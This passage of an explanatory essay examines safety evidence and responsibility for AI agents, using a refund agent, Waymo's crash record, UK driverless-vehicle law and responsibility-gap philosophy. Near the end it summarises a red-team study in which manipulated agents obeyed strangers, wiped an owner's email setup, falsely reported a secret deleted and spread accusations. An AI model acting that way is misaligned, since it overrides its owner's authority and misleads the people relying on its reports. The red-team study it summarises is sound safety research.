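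Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to the technicians having no way to know about the malfunction, and partly to the months of investigation that came before the publicity. Operators are more exposed to blame when they seem to have been able to step in. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that a failure to intervene is often the most obvious cause to observers, and that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. An "approve" button creates this exposure because it records that a named employee accepted the action.

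### An employee who approves 500 actions an hour

Suppose the retailer makes one employee approve every refund, and the employee gets through the day's 1,000 requests in two hours. That leaves 7.2 seconds for each request, which may be enough to read a one-line summary but not to compare a photograph with the order and the delivery record. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the employee also has no independent information to check it against, and even years of experience with damaged kettles would help little.

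The employee's authority is doubtful too. The button may allow a refusal, but if investigating a suspicious claim takes three minutes, each refusal takes as long as 25 approvals. An employee who has to keep up the pace will learn not to refuse. At the 5% detection rate seen at the end of Anthropic's sessions, the employee would catch roughly one harmful refund every two days.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures how much a human contributes to the result of an automated process. If a strict procedure makes the operator follow the system's indications every time, the operator's causal responsibility is zero, because the outcome would have been the same without them. An employee told to approve whatever the agent recommends is in that position, and blaming them for a false claim would clearly make them a moral crumple zone. A manager chose the pace of the work and the screen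 the employee used, so this is not a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for a harm.

The employee would be partly at fault for approving the refund if the screen had displayed a prominent warning that the parcel had arrived and the employee could have refused without penalty. The employee would also be partly at fault if the manager had allowed three minutes per claim and the employee had written a script to click the button.

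At three minutes each, checking all 1,000 claims would take 50 hours a day. In the two hours now spent on approvals, the employee could examine 40 claims properly. The retailer could select the largest claims and those from customers who claim unusually often. The other 960 would depend on the payment tool's limits and on sampling afterwards, and the retailer would have to acknowledge this openly instead of claiming that a human had approved them all. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision. In a dispute over a bad refund, such a log would show whether the employee had the delivery record on the screen or only the agent's summary.

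## What physical-world safety assumes about failures, time and operators

Most methods for finding hazards, setting limits and supervising machines come from industries whose equipment wears out, works in a known place and belongs to an identifiable company. Engineers in those industries can usually make five assumptions: failures are random and have stable rates, trials are independent, harm stays near the machine, someone has time to intervene, and the operator is known, licensed and insured. Self-driving cars are a useful test of these assumptions because they are physical machines that run on software and have a long record.

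### Failures are random and have stable rates

Random failures have physical causes, such as corrosion in a valve or radiation hitting a chip. Nobody can tell which of a thousand valves will fail next, but an engineer with records of many valves can calculate the average time between failures and plan repairs around it. Replacing a corroded valve solves the problem for years. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever its conditions recur, so a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Khlaaf gives the example of a program in which two processes wrongly use the same data at the same time. She cites the car industry's standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove such a failure.

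The refund agent has a systematic failure if timeouts in the delivery lookup cause it to refund parcels that were delivered. The failure is harder to recognize because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. The agent might issue a refund in 80% of these cases and ask for more evidence in the rest. The failure then looks random, but its cause is in the design and is present every time the lookup times out.

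Khlaaf argues that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible. This is too strong if it means that software has no useful failure rate. Slow servers and false claims turn up irregularly, so an agent that stays the same and faces a steady mix of requests will fail at a fairly steady rate. But that rate applies only to that agent and that mix, and it can jump if either changes.

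### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer checks *n* refunds and finds no faults. If each refund has the same probability *p* of being faulty, and the refunds are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer can find the highest plausible fault rate by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 records of this length would be clean.

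After 3,000 clean refunds, the bound is one in 1,000. The agent handles 1,000 requests a day, so after three days without a fault it could still average one a day. In general, showing that faults happen no more than once in a given period takes a fault-free run about three times as long. The retailer would need 90 clean days to show at most one fault a month, and three clean years to show at most one a year. A single fault during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

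The formula also assumes that the retailer would notice every fault, but a successful false claim looks like a correct refund in the payment records. If the retailer's checks catch only a third of faults, the bound becomes 9/n, and 3,000 apparently clean refunds are consistent with up to three faults a day. Crashes are much harder to overlook, especially when someone is hurt.

### The driving record

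In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked whether test drives could show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so deaths are rare per mile even though there are many. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

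Injuries are more common, so measuring their rate takes less driving. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same rule requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury, which was about three times as far as any developer had driven at the time.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure is for deaths alone, while Waymo's comparison with human drivers combines deaths and serious injuries. Waymo reports about three such crashes and estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

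The evidence on injuries of any severity is stronger because there are more crashes to count. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. With that many crashes, a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.78, so luck cannot explain the difference. The human figure includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that estimate, the reduction would still be about 74%.

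Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study supports them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contact with a driverless car, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This involved some guesswork, but all three researchers resolved any disagreements together. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) adds that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

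The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the institute found only 35% fewer reportable crashes. The two studies count different crashes and define the human benchmark differently. Waymo adjusts its benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco and 2.49 for Los Angeles. The adjustment is reasonable, but it strongly affects the size of the reported benefit.

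The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Jacobs makes this point in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* and notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. He adds that a good overall rate can hide situations in which a system behaves badly.

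Waymo's comparison, for example, uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it could not have revealed that the cars had trouble with closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's record also comes from cities with little snow. The London Assembly Transport Committee says in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it is unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's more complex roads.

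Even with these reservations, there is very good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate. A retailer is unlikely to have comparable evidence for its refund agent.

### Updates and attackers

Before each software release, Waymo reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Its crash record covers 271.3 million miles driven by many versions of the software. The company uses this record later to check whether the review process worked, not to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

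The refund agent's record has the same weakness over a much shorter period. Each time the provider changes the model, the developer edits the instructions or someone replaces a tool, the retailer has a different agent, and a cautious retailer would restart its count of fault-free refunds. If the model changes every month, no version handles more than about 30,000 requests, so the retailer can show at best that faults occur no more than once in 10,000 requests, or once every ten days. Showing a rate of one fault a year would take three years without a fault, and no version would be in use that long.

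Discarding all the old evidence after a minor change is probably too strict, since most of the agent's behaviour will stay the same. But the retailer can't use the 3/n rule to work out how much of that evidence to keep. Insurers have this problem on a larger scale. Trout and colleagues expect forecasts based on past claims to always lag behind the latest agents.

An attacker weakens the inference in a different way, because the formula treats requests as a random sample and a fraudster searches for one that works. Suppose one honest claim in a million contains a phrase that makes the agent skip its checks. A test of 3,000 refunds would miss this fault 99.7% of the time, and the fault would have a negligible effect on honest customers' claims. If a fraudster discovers the phrase and posts it online, 300 people might use it the next day, at a cost of up to $60,000. The fault rate would then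 have risen from one in a million to nearly one in four without any change to the agent.

People can also deceive a self-driving car, but they usually have to be on the same street, and few would profit from a crash. Defrauding a refund agent is profitable, and anyone with an internet connection can try it thousands of times. A clean record is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but almost no evidence that it can resist attacks. For that, the retailer needs limits that hold whatever the customer writes, and paid testers who try to break those limits.

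### Trials are independent

The 3/n rule also assumes that the outcome of one refund doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. The same assumption is roughly true of many car crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that when driverless cars crashed, they were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes therefore probably began with mistakes by other drivers, who make them independently of one another.

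By contrast, a fault in the cars' own software affects every car with the same version, which is why Waymo's June recall covered so many cars at once. The three taxis that entered a closed construction zone in November all entered it on the same day, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Three cars with the same software are more likely to make the same mistake than three human drivers, though human drivers might also do so if the signs were poor.

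A shared cause can also lie outside the cars. The Greek-language Philenews article *Ρομποτικά ταξί χωρίς οδηγό στο Λονδίνο από τον Σεπτέμβριο* describes how a large power cut in San Francisco left dozens of Waymo's cars stationary in the streets, adding to the congestion.

All the refund agent's requests on a given day depend on the same model, instructions and delivery server. If that server fails for a day, hundreds of decisions can go wrong together. For this kind of fault, the retailer has observed three days rather than 3,000 refunds. The approximation 3/n does not work for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% of days, so three days without a server failure are compatible with failures on more than half of all days. The retailer would need about 300 days without a failure to show that they affect at most one day in 100.

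The retailer can switch the server off in a test and see what the agent does, rather than wait 300 days. Deliberately creating the condition is often the best way to deal with shared causes such as a slow server, a holiday rush or a product recall, because even a long record may not include them.

Independence matters for backups too. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, independently, both will fail together once in a million uses. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, they'll fail together about once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often. A retailer that has a second AI agent check the first one's refunds may get even less protection. The two agents may use the same model, and both will accept a convincing photograph of the wrong kettle. Because there are so few model providers, even agents from different developers could share a model. A payment tool that compares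 the claim with the delivery record is a better second check because it doesn't fail for the same reasons.

### Harm stays near the machine

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed a quarry where driverless vehicles carry crushed rock between two machines while people operate a loader and an excavator nearby. Their hazards involve space and motion: a vehicle gets too close to a person, enters a dangerous area, squeezes someone, or cannot slow down and stop. Only people near the vehicles are in danger, and the quarry's owner can keep people out of certain areas and calculate how much room a vehicle needs to stop.

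A fault in a distant building can cause an injury at the quarry. A central server controls the fleet over a wireless network and can hand a vehicle over to a person with a remote control. If the server sends the handover message by mistake, the vehicle may move while nobody is controlling it. Similarly, a software fault can affect a whole fleet of robotaxis, although each crash injures only people close to the car.

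The refund agent has no surroundings in this sense. It can email a gift recipient's address to a buyer on another continent as easily as to one across the street, and the buyer can forward it to anyone. Harm also spreads through connected software. If the agent wrongly records that the kettle is back in the warehouse, the stock system may sell it to another customer, who then waits for a parcel that doesn't come and eventually asks for a refund.

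Connections like this are hard to analyse. Baumgart and Punnekkat object that STPA looks at one control action at a time, so it can miss combinations of actions and cases where connected machines have inconsistent information. In the refund example, "record a return" might look harmless to an analyst who considers the agent alone. To see the hazard, the analyst would have to know that the stock system acts on the record without checking the shelf.

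Physical harm can spread too. Wind carries radioactive material from a nuclear plant, which is one reason nuclear power has its own liability rules. Engineers can still measure distance and estimate how much material will reach a town, but a retailer has no comparable way to estimate how far an address will spread once it leaves the company.

For an agent, control over connections replaces distance. The retailer can restrict where the agent sends money and email, which records it can see, and which other systems act on its output without checking it themselves.

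### Someone has time to intervene

Many machines are slow enough for a person to stop them, or can bring themselves to a safe stop. Where the person needs time to respond, the law can require the machine to provide it. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for cars that sometimes need a human driver to take over. After issuing a "transition demand", the car must keep driving safely while the person has enough time to prepare and take control. It must give a second warning when that time runs out, and cope safely if the person never responds.

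This is a much better arrangement than expecting someone to watch constantly and react at once. It allows for a slow or inattentive human and makes the system's maker responsible for what happens then. Few approval prompts for AI agents work this way. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a claim above $200 waits, goes to another person or expires if the retailer's staff do not respond.

The refund agent's smaller payments leave no time to intervene, since the money is gone within seconds. The retailer could create that time by having the payment service hold every refund for an hour, which few customers would mind, and letting a manager cancel the whole queue. With a 30-minute reaction time, a fault that pays $200 on each request would cost about $4,200 without the hold and nothing with it, provided the manager stopped the right payments.

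The hold has to last at least as long as the longest period when nobody is paying attention. A one-hour hold that starts at 2 a.m. is useless if the first manager arrives at nine. Refunds approved overnight could instead wait until someone checks them in the morning. The same method works for emails and database changes, but not for tasks where delay does harm, such as blocking a cyberattack.

A car cannot pause halfway through a junction while someone decides what it should do next, and the San Francisco power cut showed that even stationary cars can obstruct a city. Stopping the refund agent leaves valid claims unanswered, but the retailer can usually fix that later. The agent is therefore easier to make safe than the car in this respect, as long as the operator has already built in the delay when something goes wrong.

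### A known, licensed and insured operator

A taxi has a licensed driver, a number plate and an insurance policy, so a pedestrian it injures can usually find someone to claim compensation from. Removing the driver leaves a gap in this arrangement, and Britain has designed a detailed scheme to fill it.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle that is able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road. The authorisation must specify the places and circumstances in which the vehicle can do this, much like an operational design domain. The Act then assigns responsibility to two kinds of organisation:

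- The *authorised self-driving entity* has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard. A public register records who it is.
- The *no-user-in-charge operator* has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them on journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it.

The authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator must both have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. The government can suspend an authorisation without the entity's agreement, even on suspicion while it investigates. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the driver is immune from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself. At least in criminal law, this avoids making the nearest human a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

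Compensation is covered by Part 1 of an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist because of a software fault. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not whether the owner, the manufacturer or a software company was to blame. The car's insurer pays. Once it has settled the amount, it can claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the cost.

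The insurer pays less if the cyclist was partly at fault. A policy may also exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner ignored a software update they should have known was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay the cyclist in that case, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner. This gives the owner, who is best placed to install the update, a reason to do so.

### What is in force in Britain

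Much of the scheme is not yet in operation. The table shows its status in 2026 and the nearest equivalent for the refund agent.

| Role | Responsibility | Position in 2026 | Nearest equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Keeps the vehicle up to the legal standard | Not in force | The software firm, or perhaps the model provider |
| No-user-in-charge operator | Detects and responds to problems on journeys | Not in force | The retailer |
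| Holder of a passenger permit | Runs an automated taxi or bus service | In force since 15 May 2026 | None |
| Insurer | Pays the victim, then recovers from others | In force since April 2021, but only for vehicles on a government list | The retailer's insurer, if the policy covers the loss |

In May 2026, the government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* listed no vehicles, so the insurance rule did not apply to any. This should change with the government's pilot scheme because, according to the law firm Shoosmiths, vehicles must be listed to take part.

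*Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that the rules on authorisation depend on further legislation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Its draft statement, on which consultation closed in September, would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and nobody has a direct count of how often careful and competent drivers crash.

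On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service, carrying paying passengers in cars that drive themselves. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars are licensed under older rules as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. No operator had then completed even the first stage of the process for a driverless permit in London, which the government grants with the consent of London's transport authority. In November, Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported that Waymo still had no permit and was unlikely to start its London service before 2027.

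No court or regulator has therefore tested how the complete scheme works after a driverless accident. It is a good model on paper because someone is responsible for the design and for each journey, and the victim need not wait for compensation while the companies argue. But it cannot simply be extended to agents. The insurance rule covers death, injury and damage to property, so it would not help the gift recipient whose address leaked or the retailer that paid false claims. It also depends on identifying the car that caused the accident, whereas a person whose address appears online may never find out which company's agent disclosed it.

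Britain can also keep a vehicle off the road until someone has authorised it. A retailer needs no licence to start a refund agent and may not have insurance that covers one. Customers can at least complain to the retailer, which has a name and an address, but they may not know whom to complain to when an individual runs an open-source agent on a rented server under a false name. The 2018 Act penalises vehicle owners who fail to install updates, while a retailer that uses a model on the provider's servers may have to accept a new version it did not want.

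### What is easier with software

In some respects the comparison favours agents. An operator can record every message, tool call and result, provided it keeps the log where the agent cannot edit it. It can also test the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system in which the payment tool moves no money. Car companies test in simulators too, but these have to imitate roads, weather and pedestrians, whereas the refund agent's sandbox can use the same kind of text that the agent will receive in service.

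This lets the retailer recover some of the evidence lost in an update. It can save 30,000 past requests and replay them with the new model before any customer uses it. If all the decisions are correct, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the fault rate for requests like these, and the test takes hours rather than a month.

But someone has to judge whether the decisions are correct. At three minutes each, 30,000 claims would take 1,500 hours. Staff could save time by reviewing only the claims on which the old and new models disagree. If the models disagree on 2%, reviewing those 600 claims would take 30 hours. This would reveal most new faults, but not those that both models share. Replay also can't show how a customer would have answered a question that the old agent never asked, and the replayed claims don't include kinds of fraud that nobody has thought of yet.

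The retailer can also return to the previous model within minutes if the provider still offers it, although this does not recover money already paid. Nobody can undo a collision either, so an agent may be safer to experiment with than any vehicle if its mistakes are mostly in internal records that the retailer can restore.

| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails for an agent | What the retailer can do |
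|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are random and have stable rates | Parts that wear out; to some extent, crashes on familiar streets | A new model, new instructions or an attacker can change the rate overnight | Replay old requests after each change, and have people try to defeat the limits |
| Trials are independent | Crashes that begin with different drivers' mistakes | One broken lookup can spoil a whole day's refunds | Create likely shared faults in a sandbox, and use a second check that works differently |
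| Harm stays near the machine | Quarries, fenced machinery, single car crashes | Money and personal data can go anywhere, and other systems act on false records | Restrict recipients, data and connections |
| Someone has time to intervene | Slow machines, and cars that warn the driver early enough | A payment is complete before anyone reads about it | Hold payments until someone has had a chance to check them |
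| A known, licensed and insured operator exists | Taxis with drivers; driverless cars in Britain once the full scheme is in force | An agent needs no licence, may have no insurance, and can have an anonymous operator | Name the people responsible and check the insurance before the agent starts work |

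## Responsibility, and whether autonomy leaves a gap in it

Britain's scheme for driverless cars will establish who is responsible for a journey before it begins. A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has no such scheme. Some philosophers argue that once a machine is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Whether they are right depends partly on what "responsible" means.

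### Four senses of responsibility

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) recounts four senses of "responsibility" distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One of them, capacity, is a person's ability to understand and control their own conduct, which is really a precondition for blame. For AI agents, it is more useful to separate role, causal, moral and legal responsibility.

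Suppose the retailer's lookup tool still shows delivery addresses. The model provider releases a new version of its model, and the refund agent starts attaching the whole order record to its confirmations. A man who bought a gift from a woman's wish list asks for a refund and receives her address, which she had hidden from him. He posts it online to frighten her.

| Sense | Question | Party in this case |
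|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The software firm, which had agreed to test each new model before the agent used it |
| Causal | What made the difference? | The model provider, whose new version changed the agent's behaviour |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | The buyer, who used the address to frighten her |
| Legal | Who has to answer for it in law? | The retailer, if privacy law makes it answer for the data it holds |

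Responsibility is rarely divided this neatly in real cases. The software firm also deserves blame if it skipped the test, and all four parties are causes in a wider sense, since the leak depended on the retailer's agent and the buyer's request as well as the new model. But a party can be responsible in one sense and not in another. The provider may have caused the leak without doing anything wrong, and the retailer may owe compensation even if none of its staff made a mistake. Anyone who claims that nobody is responsible for an agent's action therefore has to specify which sense of responsibility they mean.

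### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer meets this condition.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control a particular act.
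4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for that act.

Matthias explains the second step with a candle. Everybody knows what a candle does, so a person who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For a more complicated machine, the operator learns what to expect from the operating manual, and both control and responsibility pass to the operator.

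Matthias's examples for the third step include a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias doubts that society will give up machines like this, and he expects the gap to widen.

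The model behind a refund agent doesn't usually learn from the claims it handles; it stays the same until the provider replaces it. The argument can still hold despite this difference, since nobody can work out the agent's steps from its code either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also hold that gaps can occur without learning, for instance when a system is too opaque or involves too many people.

### Objections to each step

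*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies to this argument into three groups. Some people doubt that gaps exist, some accept them but see little reason for concern, and the rest are concerned but disagree about whether anyone can fill them.

The most direct objection is that the first step demands too much foresight. A drunk driver cannot predict whom they will hit, but is still responsible for driving drunk. The retailer cannot predict which refunds will be wrong, but if the agent gets 99% of requests right, the retailer can predict about ten wrong ones a day, and it chose to use the agent despite that error rate. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, saying a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he considers this a different point.

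He is right that the two are different, because a drunk driver who gets home safely has made the same bad decision as one who kills somebody. In practice, though, blame can influence only the decision to deploy. What a company should have known also matters, not just what it did know. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking what a reasonably informed party in the same role would have anticipated, so that nobody can escape responsibility by avoiding safety tests or keeping poor records.

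This objection does not remove every gap. If the retailer tested the agent, limited its payments and promptly corrected its mistakes, it may have taken a reasonable risk and deserve no blame for the mistakes that remain. But blameless accidents also happen without autonomous agents. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Autonomous agents would create a new problem if such accidents became much more common, or if the losses fell on people like the gift recipient, who never agreed to the risk.

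The third step is open to a different objection, which is that an operator can control what an agent is able to do without controlling each act. The retailer doesn't know which refunds the agent will pay, but its payment tool ensures that none exceeds $200. The lift manufacturer could likewise have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. The objection works well for agents with a narrow job. It is less convincing for general-purpose agents, and it fails when an agent gets around its limits in a way nobody knew was possible.

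Even if the first three steps are sound, the conclusion covers only blame for the particular act. Someone can still have the job of putting things right, and the law can still make someone pay, as the British insurance rule does regardless of fault. Nyholm and Lang, who write about medical AI that doctors cannot explain, suggest that the people involved voluntarily accept some moral responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. A retailer could do this by apologising to the gift recipient and helping her deal with the consequences. But the proposal depends on goodwill, and a company that expects a large claim has a strong reason not to volunteer.

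The hardest case is an agent with no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner has died. The paper suggests giving such agents a limited legal personality, as maritime law does with ships, which doesn't require anyone to believe they are conscious. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Ships are valuable, however, and an agent on a rented server may own almost nothing that could be used to pay a claim. Legal personality would also help little with a refund agent, whose owner is easy to find, and it could do harm if companies used it to protect themselves from claims.

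### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate goes wrong by treating the gap as a single problem. They describe four:

- A *culpability gap* occurs when people have a good excuse for their part in a harm, so nobody deserves blame. This is the gap in Matthias's argument.
- A *moral accountability gap* occurs when people cannot explain their own decisions to others. A member of staff who rejects a $300 claim on the agent's advice may be unable to tell the customer why.
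- A *public accountability gap* occurs when a public body cannot explain its actions to citizens, for example because a private contractor built the system that it relies on.
- An *active responsibility gap* occurs when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The IBM developers who thought a risk lay outside their job are an example.

These gaps need different remedies. Better explanations from the agent might help the member of staff, but they would not give a developer a reason to care about gift recipients. A law that makes the retailer pay for every leak would compensate victims, but the retailer might still be unable to tell them what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect one technical or legal tool to close all four.

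They also worry about the culpability gap for practical reasons. People who can reliably avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat, who could well be the employee in the moral crumple zone.

### The problem of many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning blame long before AI. In a large bureaucracy, dozens of people may each contribute a little to a bad decision, and an outsider cannot tell who did what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard it as an older source of culpability gaps and think AI adds new versions of it. It differs from the problem Matthias describes in that better records can help with it.

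One way to distinguish a problem of many hands from a real gap in blame is to imagine a complete record of what each party did and knew. If the record would show that someone should have acted differently, the problem was many hands. If everyone behaved reasonably and the harm still happened, the gap is real. When the refund agent issues refunds for delivered parcels because the lookup tool returned an empty result, a full record might show that an engineer had known about the fault for weeks.

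Hu and colleagues try to turn such a record into a calculation. A party's causal contribution is the difference its decisions made to the probability of harm:

Contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, without that party's relevant decisions)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution to the harm if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

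Suppose the agent pays 80% of false missing-parcel claims while the delivery server is down. If the software firm had made the tool report "no answer", the figure would have been 10%, so the firm's contribution is 0.7. If the retailer had sent these claims to staff during the failure, the figure would also have been 10%, so the retailer's contribution is 0.7 as well. With the provider's previous model, the figure would have been 60%, so the provider's contribution is 0.2. The contributions add up to 1.6 because the firm's safeguard or the retailer's would have prevented most of the harm on its own. The provider could not have foreseen how a tool it had never seen would behave, so its share of the responsibility is zero, and the firm and the retailer each bear half.

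The calculation is useful because it makes people state what would have happened otherwise. But people still have to judge what was foreseeable and decide how much responsibility to leave for institutions. If no party could have foreseen the harm, the formula assigns all the responsibility to institutions, which labels the responsibility gap without showing that anyone deserves blame.

### How people assign blame

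Ordinary people's judgements matter because courts often rely on common sense about causes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to hacking bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much blame it deserved.

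| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the person for money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When one party gave explicit orders and the other carried them out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. When the request was only for money, they put more blame on whichever party chose to hack. Whether the AI chose only the method or also the aim made almost no difference.

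Another experiment added the AI's developer, which in one version had skipped its security tests. Participants considered this developer about as much a cause of the loss as the AI that did the hacking. Including this developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people who readily blame an AI can still hold the company behind it responsible, which suggests that most of them don't see a complete gap in responsibility.

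The ratings also depended on how the story described the system. When the story presented the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, blame for the user who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. In a real dispute, a company might appear less responsible because its lawyers described the system as having more components.

These are opinions about an invented crime, and they do not settle who deserves blame. The user in the stories was a private person, not a business that profits from the agent, and no story included an employee whose job was to approve the AI's actions. The results therefore do not contradict Elish's finding that the nearest human overseer often takes the blame. Blaming the AI also does little for a victim, since the AI cannot pay compensation.

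### Who is at fault when agents obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to assign fault when agents deal with several people. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and almost unrestricted control of a computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and each had an owner.

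In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, and the researcher approved. The agent then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server. The agent's owner had to reinstall the email setup.

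Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the model provider. They leave the question open and conclude that responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. That is too pessimistic for this case, because although several people contributed, a complete record shows what each of them did. The researcher asked for the deletion and approved the reset, and the owner had let strangers give instructions to an agent that was able to carry them out.

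Other cases support the conclusion better. One researcher impersonated an agent's owner and had the agent send false accusations about a person to its email contacts. A simple log of that exchange might wrongly identify the owner as the source. In another case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without anyone asking it to. If the second agent had done harm, its owner would have had to trace the cause through another person's agent to a stranger.

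The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Its agents had far more freedom than a sensible operator would give a refund agent. In some tests they also refused requests, such as forging the sender of an email or altering stored messages directly.

### The Hugging Face breach

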